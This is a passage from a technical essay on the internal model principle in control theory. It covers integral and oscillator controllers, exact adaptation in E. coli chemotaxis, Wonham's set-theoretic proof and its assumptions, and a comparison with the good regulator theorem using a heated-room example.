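When x is zero, z₁ and z₂ obey the same equations as w₁ and w₂. The error drives them until z₂ = (10/(2b)) sin t. The amplitude of z₂ is then 5 at b = 1 and 5.56 at b = 0.9, and x goes to zero in both cases. The loop is stable for every positive b, as it was with the integrator.

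The oscillator's frequency must match the disturbance's. If the disturbance is 10% faster, at 10 sin(1.1t), the same controller leaves an error of amplitude 0.94. Against a constant disturbance of 10, it leaves an error of 2, the same as without the oscillator. A controller needs both an integrator and an oscillator to cancel constant and oscillating disturbances together.

A single integrator also cannot fully cancel a steadily growing disturbance. If d grows by one unit per unit of time, the integral controller settles into a constant error of 0.5 when b = 1. Removing that error takes two integrators in series, which can generate a straight line without any input.

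The controller's designer must therefore know the exosystem's law exactly, but does not need exact knowledge of the plant. Bin and colleagues note that classical linear regulators cannot handle uncertainty in the exosystem. Since the mid-1990s, control theorists have developed adaptive methods that estimate unknown parts of this law, such as a frequency, while the system runs.

### What the copy contains

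The controller contains a copy of S, the law by which the disturbance or target changes. An integrator has built in only that the disturbance stays constant, and it arrives at the disturbance's size by accumulating error. An oscillator has a frequency built in, and it arrives at the amplitude and timing in the same way.

The controller need not copy the plant's law. The controller u = −4x − 2z gives zero error for any plant ẋ = −ax + bu + d in which b is positive and a is greater than −4b, including plants that are unstable without control. Neither a nor b appears in the controller. A designer needs some knowledge of the plant to choose gains that keep the loop stable, in this case mainly the sign of b. For difficult plants the stabiliser may well include a model of the plant, but the theorem does not require one.

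The controller needs to represent even the exosystem only as far as it affects the required input. Suppose the target is a constant r instead of zero, so that the exosystem has two constant states, d and r. The required input is then (r − d)/b, and a single integrator is enough because it has to hold only this one number. Lowering d has the same effect on the required input as raising r by the same amount.

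In the heated room, the controller's state reveals little about the world. With the door seal intact and a temperature of 0 °C outside, an integral controller settles at 2,000 watts. When the seal wears out, the integral builds up until the heater supplies 2,500 watts. The controller would also settle at 2,500 watts with an intact seal and −5 °C outside. Nobody could tell from its state whether the seal was worn or the day was colder, but it regulates perfectly in both cases because regulation does not require distinguishing them.

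### Regulating without a copy

Exact knowledge of b and d can replace the copy. If b is always exactly 1 and d is always exactly 10, the controller u = −4x − 10 gives zero error with a fixed offset and no internal state. The error becomes 0.22 if b falls to 0.9, and 0.4 if d rises to 12. Feedforward control with u = −d measures d with a sensor, so it works for any disturbance, constant or oscillating, but b must still be exactly 1. More generally, a controller u = −Kd gives zero error only if bK = 1, so any small change in b causes an error. This is why Francis and Wonham could conclude that robust regulation requires feedback of the regulated variable as well as a model.

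There is a way round this that the linear theorem excludes. Let the controller measure both x and d, and adjust K as it runs:

u = −4x − Kd, K̇ = xd.

This controller is nonlinear because it multiplies one signal by another. The quantity x² + (1 − bK)²/b never increases, and its rate of change is −2(1 + 4b)x², so x goes to zero for every positive b. This holds even if d = 10 sin t, although the controller contains no oscillator. At zero error K is constant, and the oscillation in the controller's output comes straight from the sensor. The controller stores 1/b, which describes the actuator, but nothing about how the disturbance changes. So a controller that can observe the disturbance can be robust to changes in b without copying the disturbance's law.

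The controller therefore needs the copy when the error is its only source of information, because the error provides no further information once it has been regulated to zero.

### Integral feedback in bacteria

Biologists have used the principle to ask what a system that regulates well contains. The best-studied case is the bacterium *E. coli*. It swims towards food in straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends, so it compares them over time and tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant is rising. When the concentration rises suddenly and stays high, tumbling drops at once and then returns to its earlier rate over minutes. Biologists call this return "exact adaptation". In control terms, the attractant concentration is the disturbance and the tumbling rate is the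 regulated output.

Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a teaching text, explains the mechanism. Receptors in the cell membrane switch between active and inactive forms, and active ones cause tumbling. Attractant makes them less active. An enzyme called CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active again, and another enzyme, CheB, removes the groups. In a simplified version of the model that Barkai and Leibler published in 1997, the number m of methylated receptors obeys

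ṁ = V_R − V_B a/(k + a),

where a is the number of active methylated receptors, V_R and V_B are the maximum working rates of the two enzymes, and k is a constant. The attractant does not appear in this equation. Methylation rises when activity is below a certain level and falls when it is above, so m accumulates the deviation just as z did. It can come to rest only at a = kV_R/(V_B − V_R), whatever the concentration of attractant.

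This assumes that CheR works at full capacity however many receptors there are, and that CheB acts only on active receptors. If CheB also removes methyl groups from inactive receptors, the integrator leaks, and adaptation is exact only for finely tuned enzyme levels.

The model predicts that doubling V_R will change the activity at which the cell settles and how fast it gets there, but that adaptation will remain exact. Alon and colleagues tested this in 1999. They deleted the gene for CheR and put it back under the control of a chemical switch, which let them vary the amount of the enzyme. They then added a saturating dose of attractant and counted tumbles on video. In the data that Biocircuits took from their graphs, raising CheR from 0.4 to 5.7 times its normal level cut the adaptation time from 22 minutes to 1 and raised the settled tumbling rate from 0.19 to 0.65 per second. The precision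 of adaptation, which is the tumbling rate of unstimulated cells divided by that of adapted ones, showed no trend with CheR level.

Alon and colleagues also disabled a feedback loop in which the receptor complex activates CheB. Cells without this loop still adapted exactly, although many biologists had thought it was responsible for exact adaptation.

The individual precision values range from 0.82 to 1.16, so the experiment rules out large errors but can't distinguish exact adaptation from adaptation with an error of several per cent. In *Precision and Kinetics of Adaptation in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues (2010) later reported a measurable loss of precision from about 10 micromolar of the attractant methyl-aspartate. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) also found errors, in *Imprecision of adaptation in Escherichia coli chemotaxis*, although they too attribute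 adaptation to integral feedback. Strong proportional feedback can also reduce an error to a few per cent, so the case for an integrator in the cell rests at least as much on the known chemistry of methylation as on the precision of adaptation.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) connected this work with control theory in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*. They proved that integral control is built into the structure of Barkai and Leibler's model, and argued that any robust implementation of perfect adaptation needs some form of it. The proof applies to the bacterium only as far as the model's two assumptions hold there.

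Francis and Wonham's theorem does not fit a cell well, because it assumes a system already divided into plant and controller, and a cell has no obvious dividing line. Sontag (2003), in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, also objects to the robustness condition. In *E. coli*, it would require adaptation to survive even arbitrary direct connections between the attractant and the motors, which seems hard to test experimentally. But some condition must replace it, because a system whose output is always zero also "adapts" to everything and contains no model.

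Sontag instead requires signal detection, meaning that a sudden change in the input must show up in the output before the output returns to normal. Under this condition and some technical ones, he proved that a system that adapts to a class of recurring inputs contains a subsystem that is driven only by the output and can generate all those inputs.

The first example shows the idea behind the linear case. Eliminating z from the integral controller at b = 1 leaves one equation for the loop as a whole:

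ẍ + 5ẋ + 2x = ḋ.

The disturbance appears only through its rate of change, so a constant disturbance has no lasting effect. Integrating both sides once gives ẋ + 5x + 2∫x dt = d + c, where c is a constant. The equation again contains an integral of the output, although the equation for the whole loop contained no separate controller. The same step works for any stable linear system that responds to changes in its input but has no lasting response to a constant input.

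Sontag applies the theorem to a published model of *E. coli* in which x₁ and x₂ are the concentrations of free and attractant-bound receptors. The integrator is the sum x₁ + x₂, whose rate of change is proportional to the output. Sontag concedes that the theorem is unnecessary here, since the integrator can be found directly from the equations. The theorem is meant for systems whose equations are unknown, where it can rule out proposed mechanisms that have no integrator.

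An integrator can be much better hidden than that. Bin and colleagues discuss a common type of biochemical circuit in which an input u promotes an output y directly and also suppresses it through an intermediate substance x. With all constants set to 1,

ẋ = u − x, ẏ = u/x − y.

For any constant positive u, x settles at u and y settles at 1, so the circuit adapts perfectly. It contains the internal model that the theorem requires, although it looks like pure feedforward because y affects nothing else. The integrator is the quantity z = ln x − y. In its derivative the terms in u cancel, leaving ż = y − 1, so z accumulates the deviation of the output from its settled value. No substance in the circuit has the concentration z, and a biologist who measured x and y separately would find no integrator in either.

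The bacterium also shows that a richer model can make a regulator worse at its job. A cell swimming up a gradient meets a steadily rising concentration, which a single integrator cannot cancel. Its receptors stay slightly less active than usual throughout the climb, so it tumbles less and keeps going. With a second integrator in series, the cell would adapt to the climb as well and lose the signal it steers by.

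## The principle restated for general systems, and its assumptions

In the 1980s control theorists began to extend the internal model principle to nonlinear systems. Hepburn and Wonham proved that, under assumptions examined below, a controller that regulates a smooth nonlinear system perfectly through error feedback contains a copy of the exosystem. The linear theory also guarantees that a suitable controller will keep regulating perfectly when the plant changes, but this guarantee mostly fails for nonlinear systems.

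### Nonlinear plants

For a nonlinear plant, the equations of the general problem become

ẇ = s(w)
ẋ = f(w, x, u)
e = h(w, x).

In 1990 Isidori and Byrnes published the matching regulator equations. These ask for a motion of the plant, x = π(w), and an input, u = c(w), that together keep the error at zero:

(∂π/∂w) s(w) = f(w, π(w), c(w))
0 = h(w, π(w)).

These equations mean the same as in the linear case, but π and c can now be nonlinear, and the equations are partial differential equations, as *Nonparametric Steady-State Learning for Nonlinear Output Feedback Regulation* (2024) notes.

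A curved c creates frequencies that the exosystem does not have. Take the plant ẋ = −x + u + d again, with w₁ = 10 sin t, and suppose the disturbance is disproportionately large at the peaks of w₁, so that d = w₁ + 0.004w₁³. Since 4 sin³ t = 3 sin t − sin 3t, this gives d = 13 sin t − sin 3t. The controller with one oscillator, which cancelled 10 sin t exactly, also cancels 13 sin t but leaves an error of amplitude 0.18 at the higher frequency. Adding a second oscillator at three times the frequency of the first removes that error.

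Nothing in the exosystem oscillates at that speed. The second oscillator reflects how the plant responds to the disturbance. In a linear system the controller needs to copy only the exosystem, but in a nonlinear system the signals it must generate depend on both the exosystem and the plant. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* describes this by saying that their roles "mix up".

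This is no obstacle if the designer knows the curve, because the controller can keep a copy of w₁ and output −(w₁ + 0.004w₁³). For a broad class of plants, some controller with finitely many state variables brings the error to zero, as long as the plant is exactly as specified. Partial knowledge of the curve can also be enough. If the designer knows only that it is a cubic polynomial, the disturbance can contain only a constant and the first three frequencies, so an integrator and three oscillators will cancel it whatever the coefficients are.

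But if the curve can be any continuous function close to a straight line, no smooth controller with finitely many state variables can guarantee zero error, even for the simple plant ẋ = w₁ + u with a fully known exosystem. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* proves this by counting dimensions. While the error is zero, the controller runs on its own, so its output depends only on its starting state, and a smooth controller with n state variables can generate at most an n-dimensional family of signals. However small the allowed deviation from the straight line, the deviation can add any sufficiently weak mixture of a constant and N harmonics to the disturbance. These mixtures form a family of 2N + 1 dimensions, and N can be arbitrarily large, so every such controller fails for some of them.

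| Plant and exosystem | Internal model | What survives small changes in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear plant, known linear exosystem | One copy per regulated output | Zero error |
| Nonlinear plant, small constant disturbance | Integrator | Zero error |
| Polynomial plant of fixed degree, known linear exosystem | Finite set of oscillators | Zero error |
| General nonlinear plant, periodic disturbance | Finite set of oscillators | Those frequencies vanish from the error, others remain |
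| General nonlinear plant | Nonlinear model | Small error; zero only for the plant as specified |

The fourth row also assumes that the whole loop settles into a periodic motion.

The counting argument does not apply to a controller with infinitely many state variables. Astolfi, Praly and Marconi (2021), in *Nonlinear Robust Periodic Output Regulation of Minimum Phase Systems*, consider disturbances that repeat with a known period, acting on plants whose hidden internal motions settle down when the error is zero. They show that a controller with an oscillator at every multiple of the basic frequency brings the error to zero, and that with finitely many oscillators the remaining error falls in inverse proportion to their number. The designer needs to know the period but not the exosystem's law. The infinite controller is a strange sort of model because it can generate every signal with that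 period, so the period is all one can learn from it about the exosystem.

In *Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems*, Zha and Zhang (2026) find that exact robust regulation with a finite linear internal model is impossible in general even for linear systems, if their parameters vary over time. One of the two causes they identify is the actuator's strength. Suppose this varies as b = 1 + μ cos t, where μ is fixed but unknown, and the disturbance is a constant 10. The required input is then −10/(1 + μ cos t). A finite linear model can generate only weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of signals, and no such list can produce the required input for every μ between, say, −0.5 and 0.5. Zha and Zhang recommend aiming for a small, bounded error instead.

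Even where exact regulation is possible, it can require more precision than a designer can achieve. Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, object that the principle requires an exact generator of the external signals, when outside the laboratory there may be no true parameter value to tune it to. They exempt the integrator, which can generate any constant without tuning, and think this explains why integral control has been the theory's clearest success. They think adaptive controllers, which tune themselves, are less robust as a result. They propose regulating only discrete events, such as when a neuron fires, and letting the trajectory between events vary. They concede that no theory of this exists yet.

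### The principle in sets and functions

These results concern whether perfect regulation is possible. Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, assumed a controller that already achieves it and asked what must follow, without using calculus or geometry. In the 2018 note, Wonham reduced the argument further, to sets and functions. Huang, Isidori and colleagues (2019), in *Internal models in control, biology and neuroscience*, present the abstract theory as applicable to a large class of systems.

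A heater with three settings is enough to show every part of it. Divide the day into night, morning and afternoon, which follow each other in a cycle, and suppose the room needs the heater on high at night, on low in the morning and off in the afternoon. The room responds within each period, and the error is the number of settings by which the heater is too strong or too weak. When the error is zero, the controller moves to the next setting in the cycle high, low, off. Otherwise it works out from the error which setting would have been right, and moves to the one after that. (If the error fits no setting, it simply moves on.)

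A state of the total system consists of the states of the exosystem, the plant and the controller, for example (night, 0, high). X is the set of all such states, 45 in this case, and the function α: X → X gives the next state for each, so α(night, 0, high) = (morning, 0, low). E is the set of exosystem states, which follow their own law α_E, and C is the set of controller states. The map γ: X → C gives the controller's state, so γ(night, 0, high) = high.

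The target set K contains the total states that count as good, here the nine with zero error. The system can be in some of these only by chance. For example, the state (night, 0, low) can occur only at the start, if the room happens to be warm when someone switches the heater on. One step later it is morning and the heater is off when it should be on low, so the system has left K.

Wonham makes four assumptions about such a system.

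Internal stability means that the exosystem eventually determines everything else. Formally, there is an injective map i: E → X that respects the two laws, meaning that α(i(e)) = i(α_E(e)), and from any starting point the system eventually enters the set A = i(E) and stays there. For the heater, i(night) = (night, 0, high), i(morning) = (morning, 0, low) and i(afternoon) = (afternoon, 0, off). The system enters A, which consists of these three states, within two steps.

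Perfect regulation means that A lies inside K, so the error is zero once the system has settled.

Error feedback means that nothing outside the controller influences it while the error is zero. Formally, if x and x′ are both in K and γ(x) = γ(x′), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(x′)). A heater on low in a room at the right temperature always switches off next, whatever the time of day. A controller whose next setting depended on a weather sensor would break this rule, because (night, 0, low) and (morning, 0, low) would lead to different settings. The condition is called error feedback because the error is the controller's only input, and that input is zero inside K. Harwood, who explains the 1976 theorem in *The Internal Model Principle*, at first found the name baffling, because a controller unaffected by the world inside K seems to do the opposite of feedback.

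Detectability means that the sequence of controller states is enough to identify the settled state the system started from. Formally, if x and x′ are in A, and γ(αⁿ(x)) = γ(αⁿ(x′)) for every n = 0, 1, 2, …, then x = x′. For the heater, the first setting alone is enough to identify the starting state.

The 1976 version also requires every controller state to occur somewhere in K, but Harwood prefers to treat this as a definition, which excludes from C any state that the controller never uses in K.

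### The proof

The theorem has three conclusions, and each takes a few lines.

The controller has a law of its own on K. To define this law, α_C, take any controller state c, choose some x in K with γ(x) = c, and let α_C(c) = γ(α(x)). Several choices of x may be available, but by error feedback they all give the same answer. So

α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in K,

and no other law satisfies this equation, because every c comes from some x in K. In the example, three states in K have the heater on high, one for each time of day, and all three lead to low. The law is high → low → off → high.

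This law matches the exosystem's. Let m(e) = γ(i(e)) be the controller state that accompanies the exosystem state e once the system has settled. By perfect regulation i(e) is in K, so the equation above applies to it:

α_C(m(e)) = γ(α(i(e))) = γ(i(α_E(e))) = m(α_E(e)).

This requires internal states to evolve as the world does. For the heater, m(night) = high and m(morning) = low, and the controller moves from high to low when the exosystem moves from night to morning.

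The match m is injective, meaning that no two exosystem states share a controller state. Suppose m(e) = m(e′). Since the controller follows a law of its own, it passes through the same states from then on in both cases, so m(α_Eⁿ(e)) = m(α_Eⁿ(e′)) for every n. By detectability i(e) = i(e′), and since i is injective, e = e′. The controller therefore contains a complete copy of the exosystem, so the heater needs at least three states to regulate against a cycle of three states that it can detect.

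### Deriving error feedback from robustness

The proof establishes what Wonham calls Assertion 1, that error feedback and perfect regulation together imply an internal model. The more ambitious Assertion 2 states that if regulation is perfect and structurally stable, the controller must use error feedback and therefore contain an internal model. This is the abstract counterpart of Francis and Wonham's linear result, in which robustness requires both feedback and the model.

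The argument introduces parameters for the exosystem, the plant and the controller, and requires internal stability, perfect regulation and detectability for every combination of their values. Changing the parameters changes which states occur together once the system has settled. Let i_P(e) and i_C(e) be the plant's and controller's parts of i(e), and let R, S and T be the shifts that parameter changes cause in the exosystem's, plant's and controller's states. If F is the controller's full update rule, which may so far depend on everything, then

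F[R(e), S(i_P(e)), T(i_C(e))] = T(i_C(α_E(e))).

The right-hand side contains neither R nor S, so the exosystem's and plant's states can vary on the left without affecting the controller's next state. If they vary over all possibilities, F cannot depend on them, and the controller is autonomous. Wonham calls this full variation "rich parameter perturbation" and describes it as the crucial assumption.

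If the house had thick walls that delayed the cold by one period, the room would need the high setting in the morning, low in the afternoon and off at night. Still thicker walls would shift the high setting to the afternoon. A single controller that regulates all three houses must switch from high to low when it is night in the original house, morning in the second and afternoon in the third. So when the error is zero, the next setting cannot depend on the time of day. A controller that followed a weather sensor would work only in the original house.

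In Wonham's wording, the plant's state also varies over its whole set. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the controller would then move from high to low even when the room was too cold, and could never correct an error. The argument requires only the plant states where the error is zero.

Even with this repair, robustness does not establish error feedback without the richness assumption. A controller could first learn from its errors which house it is in, store that along with the setting, and then follow the weather sensor. It would regulate all three houses perfectly. Its state "high, first house" would only ever occur at night, so the comparison across houses would never apply to it. The richness assumption therefore excludes a controller that adapts to its plant and remembers what it has learned, as capable systems ordinarily do.

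### What the controller cannot tell apart

If the controller fails to detect part of the exosystem, the first two conclusions of the theorem still hold, but m may map different exosystem states to the same controller state. Wonham remarks that one could drop the detectability assumption by replacing the exosystem with its "observable factor", which treats exosystem states as one if they always produce the same controller states.

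How much this removes depends on the task. Suppose the room needs the high setting at night and the low setting in the morning and afternoon. A controller that stored only the current setting could not determine whether low should be followed by low or by high. It needs two internal states that both produce the low setting, so it still has three states and the exosystem is still detectable. But if the room needs the low setting at night too, a controller with one state regulates perfectly. The observable factor then also has one state, and the "model" consists of that state and the rule that it never changes. A cycle of three states cannot be reduced to two, because if m merges night with morning, the matching of the laws forces it to merge morning with afternoon too.

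The adaptive controller u = −4x − Kd from the linear examples is a more realistic case. Its only state variable, K, is constant at zero error, so its value does not indicate the phase of an oscillating disturbance. The observable factor is again a single state, even though regulation is perfect and robust.

In *The Internal Model Principle* Harwood defends detectability as a rule for labelling. Two states of the world should count as different only if the difference eventually affects what the controller does, since the controller can't reasonably be expected to model a difference it cannot detect. This is reasonable, but it makes the third conclusion much weaker than it sounds, because the controller will certainly track every distinction that remains once we remove the ones it fails to track.

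### Noise

A controller that must keep correcting for noise is not autonomous. Baltieri and colleagues call autonomy on the target set "quite a strong assumption" and point out that many control strategies violate it, including ordinary error feedback when there is noise and the target includes a margin.

Suppose the household accepts any temperature between 19 and 21 °C, and people keep opening the front door at unpredictable times. A sensible controller turns the heater up a little when the room is at 19.2 °C and down when it is at 20.8 °C. Both temperatures are in the target set, and the heater may have been at the same setting in each case, so the controller's next state depends on the room as well as on its own present state. The law α_C therefore doesn't exist, and the proof fails at its first step.

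Narrowing the target to exactly 20 °C does not make the theorem apply either. The controller would then receive no input at zero error, as the theorem requires, but with people opening the door the error never stays at zero, so regulation is not perfect. A milder form of this difficulty arises without noise, because the error in a linear loop shrinks towards zero but usually never reaches it. In that case one can apply the theorem to the limiting motion, in which the error is exactly zero, but a system under constant random disturbance has no such limit.

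### One settled state for each state of the world

Wonham's definition of internal stability also assumes that the map i gives each exosystem state exactly one settled total state, which has little to do with stability. Baltieri and colleagues state this assumption separately, as an isomorphism between the whole settled system and the part of the environment that occurs in it. They regard it as arguably the core of Hepburn and Wonham's version of the principle, but find it "hard to motivate in practice".

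It does hold in a stable linear loop, where the matrices Π and Σ give the settled states of the plant and the controller, but it can easily fail in other systems. If the heater's controller also has a counter that tracks the day of the week, the heater still regulates the room perfectly, but the settled system now has 21 states, seven for each time of day. Night no longer corresponds to a single controller state, so there is no function m from the exosystem to the controller. Such a function can also fail to exist when a nonlinear plant has two stable ways of running under the same disturbance and past events determine which one it is in.

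Without this assumption, Baltieri and colleagues prove a weaker theorem. They assume that the system divides into environment, plant and controller, that it always reaches the target set and stays there, and that the controller is autonomous from then on. They count one system as a model of another if a map from the second to the first respects the laws of both. The map can merge states but must reach every state of the model. Under these assumptions, the settled controller is a model of the whole settled system, including the controller itself.

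The theorem applies to the heater with the weekday counter, but this example shows how little the theorem guarantees. The controller models the total system partly because it contains the counter, which is part of that system but has no bearing on the weather. Because the map can merge states, a controller with a single settled state also counts as a model of any system. The isomorphism is needed to conclude that the controller models the environment in particular.

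The same gap came up in a comment on Harwood's explanation. Harwood had argued that because the map between settled total states and controller states is injective, the controller and environment match one to one. A reader doubted this step, and Harwood agreed that it was sloppy and that the theorem's conditions allow two controller states to occur with the same environment state. One can merge the two states afterwards, but that is a choice about how to describe the controller and does not follow from its success.

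### Whether the theorem assumes its conclusion

Another reader of *The Internal Model Principle* found the result extremely trivial and asked whether it just assumed its conclusion. Harwood answered that this "sounds about right". By Harwood's account, Wonham adds the claim that the assumptions hold naturally in real systems whenever a controller is doing its job, and were not chosen just to obtain the result. Harwood thought this claim had its own problems.

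The complaint is largely correct about the mathematics. Under the error feedback assumption, the controller's next state inside K depends only on its present one, and the first conclusion names that dependence. Given the other assumptions, detectability is equivalent to injectivity. If all the settled states have different controller states, the first entry in the sequence already identifies the starting point. The second conclusion follows by applying the first to the states in A.

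Every valid theorem's conclusion is in some sense contained in its assumptions, so this one's value depends on whether its assumptions are easier to check than its conclusion. For an engineer, they often are. The wiring diagram of a thermostat shows that the error is its only input, and a calculation shows that the loop is stable. The engineer can then conclude from the theorem that the thermostat cannot track a repeating timetable perfectly unless it contains something that repeats in the same way, even though the diagram does not make this obvious.

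An investigator studying a brain or a trained neural network has no such diagram. Perfect regulation can be tested from outside by observing the system's behaviour. But checking error feedback requires knowing how the system's next internal state depends on its present one, and checking detectability requires knowing which internal states accompany which states of the world. Anyone who knew both would already know by direct inspection whether the system contains a model.

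## The two results applied to the same regulation problem

Suppose the temperature outside the heated room follows a 24-hour cycle between 0 and 10 °C,

T_o = 5 + 5 sin ωt, with ω = 2π/24 per hour.

The room still loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the street. To keep the arithmetic short, let it be so light that it settles within minutes. Its temperature is then

T = T_o + bu/100,

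where u is the controller's output in watts and b is the heater's strength, nominally 1. Holding the room at 20 °C takes u = 100(20 − T_o), which averages 1,500 watts and varies by 500 watts either way.

### Two controllers with the same output

The good regulator theorem requires a list of states, so we read the outside temperature every hour. The cycle passes through 13 different temperatures, most of them twice a day, once while the air is warming and once while it is cooling. If the heater runs at constant power, the room also takes 13 different temperatures, and the entropy of the outcome is 3.67 bits. A regulator that reads the outside temperature and outputs 100(20 − T_o) reduces the entropy to zero. Its output is a function of the state, as the theorem requires of the simplest optimal regulator. It has no memory, and nothing in it reflects that the temperatures form a cycle, so it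 would regulate just as well if the 24 readings came in a random order.

In a room with heavy walls, S would have to include the temperature of the walls, and the heater's output would depend on that too. Control theorists call such a controller a full-information regulator. *Output Regulation of Linear Stochastic Systems* (Mellone and Scarciotti, 2021) uses a version with no internal state, whose output is a weighted sum of the plant's state and the exosystem's state.

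Francis and Wonham's controller receives only the error, e = T − 20. One that works is

u = p + q, ṗ = −10e, q̇ = ωr − 50e, ṙ = −ωq,

with time in hours. The number p is an integrator, while q and r form an oscillator with a period of 24 hours. Within about a week p settles at 1,500 watts, q swings by 500 watts either way, and the error is practically zero. According to the principle, every linear controller that receives only the error, and removes it completely despite small changes in the room and heater, contains both of these parts.

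Both controllers now deliver the same power at every moment. The error-driven one also satisfies the conclusion of the good regulator theorem, since its settled output is a function of the outside temperature. Their internal states differ, however. Twice a day the outside temperature is 5 °C and both controllers output 1,500 watts. The memoryless regulator is in the same state both times. In the error-driven controller, r is −500 when the outside air is warming and +500 when it is cooling, and the value of r determines whether the output falls or rises next.

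Wonham illustrates the principle with Mark Twain's account of learning to pilot a Mississippi steamboat, in which an older pilot advises steering by the remembered shape of the river and ignoring the one in view. Once the error is zero, the oscillator likewise generates its output from its internal state alone, whereas Conant and Ashby's regulator relies on a current observation for each action.

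### Changing one condition at a time

Suppose first that each hour's temperature differs from the cycle by a random amount between −1 and +1 °C. The good regulator theorem still applies if we round the temperatures so that there are finitely many states. A regulator that measures the actual temperature can use the same function as before and still bring the entropy to zero. The internal model principle no longer applies to the actual error, because that error never stays at zero.

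Mellone and Scarciotti reach a similar conclusion for linear systems with continuous random noise. Zero error would require the controller to receive the noise itself, which they call unrealistic. They therefore design controllers that estimate the noise afterwards from periodic measurements. Some error always remains, but it shrinks as the measurements become more frequent.

In the linear room, the principle still applies to the mean error at each hour of the day, taken over many days. The random departures cancel out, so the mean obeys the same equations as the room without noise. A controller that receives only the error and robustly brings this mean to zero needs the integrator and the oscillator.

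If the noise is removed and the heater weakens to b = 0.9, the memoryless regulator still outputs 100(20 − T_o), which leaves the room at 18 + 0.1T_o, between 18 and 19 °C. Each outside temperature again produces a different room temperature, so the entropy returns to 3.67 bits. This is the same as with the heater at constant power, although the room temperature now varies by one degree instead of ten.

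The theorem still holds for the weakened heater, for which the best function is about 111(20 − T_o), but it does not explain how a regulator could get from the old function to the new one. Conant and Ashby allow the probabilities of the states to drift, but not the function ψ that turns actions and states into outcomes. Including b in the state would solve this formally, but the best output would then depend on both T_o and b, so the regulator would have to receive b as well. The internal model principle covers this kind of change, and the error-driven controller handles it without receiving b. Its integrator rises to 1,667 watts, the oscillator's swing grows to 556 watts, and the error returns to zero.

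Adding a thermometer on the outside wall doesn't change how the good regulator theorem applies, because the theorem already assumes the regulator has this information. But if the heater's strength, b, is fixed and known, the thermometer lets the error-driven controller switch to the memoryless function, which needs no copy of the weather's cycle. If b may drift, a linear controller still needs the copy, because any fixed weighting of the thermometer's reading is right for only one value of b. At other values it leaves an error made up of a constant and a 24-hour wave.

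A nonlinear controller can avoid this, as in the earlier example with a self-adjusting K. Here the controller outputs K(20 − T_o), and K settles at 100/b. Neither version of the principle implies that this controller contains a copy of the daily cycle.

How much an outside reading helps also depends on how much information it carries. In ordinary linear feedback, reducing the effect of disturbances at some frequencies increases it at others, a limit named after the engineer Hendrik Bode. *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information* extends this limit to controllers that receive advance notice of the disturbance through a channel of limited capacity. Under suitable assumptions, the new limit differs from Bode's only by a constant that measures the rate of information through the channel.

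In the last variation, the designer does not know the length of the cycle. The memoryless regulator is unaffected because its performance does not depend on the order of the temperatures. The error-driven controller with its 24-hour oscillator does much worse. If the cycle lasts 20 hours, the room temperature swings by 0.89 °C either side of the target. The linear principle still applies to each possible length separately, so perfect regulation against a 20-hour cycle requires a 20-hour oscillator. A finite set of fixed oscillators therefore cannot provide perfect regulation across a continuous range of lengths.

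In the set-theoretic version, we can treat the cycle's length as part of the exosystem's state. Suppose the cycle can last any whole number of hours from 20 to 28. The exosystem then has 20 + 21 + … + 28 = 216 states. Different lengths require different sequences of heater outputs, so the controller must eventually pass through different states, and Wonham's detectability condition holds automatically. Given his other assumptions, the settled controller has a separate state for each of the 216 exosystem states, so its state determines both the cycle's length and the position in it. The theorem does not show how the controller could have obtained the length from its errors.

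### The results side by side

The set-theoretic principle has its own column because the version with fixed parameters proves less about changes in the plant than the linear theorem does.

| | Good regulator theorem | Linear internal model principle | Set-theoretic principle, fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Lowest possible entropy of the outcome | Error tends to exactly zero | System enters the target set and stays there |
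| Information the regulator receives | The system's state, or a signal that determines it | The error | Any signal off target, none on target |
| Object modelled | State of the regulated system at one moment | Law of the exosystem, as far as it affects the required input | Law of the exosystem |
| Mapping | Function from system states to actions, which may merge states | Linear map from exosystem states to controller states, with one copy of the law per regulated output | Injective map from exosystem states to controller states |
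| Dynamics included | No | Yes | Yes |
| Successful regulators covered | Only the simplest | All linear error-feedback controllers that regulate perfectly and robustly | All that satisfy the four assumptions |
| Parameter changes covered | No | Small changes in the plant | No |

The row on successful regulators can mislead. The principle covers every controller that meets its conditions, but many controllers that work well enough in practice do not meet them. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) discusses an ordinary on/off thermostat, which switches the heating on when the room is slightly too cold and off when it is slightly too warm, so the temperature oscillates within a narrow band. The controller has no integrator, and the principle does not require one, because the error never settles at zero. The good regulator theorem does not apply either if a steadier output would give a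 lower entropy. Neither result would then imply that the thermostat contains or is a model of anything, even if it keeps the household comfortable.

### The disagreement over feedback

Conant and Ashby dismissed error-controlled regulation as "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because the entropy of the outcome cannot reach zero with error control. In their cow example, a stream of ice-cold air makes the temperature recorded in the brain rise without falling first, whereas a regulator driven by error would have to wait for a fall before responding. But in the room with a regular daily cycle, error feedback eventually holds the temperature at exactly 20 °C, so the entropy of the settled outcome is zero.

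The disagreement comes from different assumptions about the disturbance. A controller can't anticipate a sudden stream of cold air, so the first error is its first evidence of the disturbance. If the disturbance follows a regular cycle, the errors of the first few days contain all the information the controller needs to predict later disturbances and cancel them without waiting for new errors.

A result from information theory covers both situations. Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, consider a loop in which the error at step k is the disturbance dₖ plus the effect of control actions based on earlier errors. They prove that the largest possible error is at least

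½ · 2^h, where h = h(dₖ | d₀, …, dₖ₋₁).

Here h is entropy for continuous quantities, which measures how uncertain the present disturbance is given all earlier ones. The bound holds for any controller that acts only on earlier errors, including one that uses machine learning.

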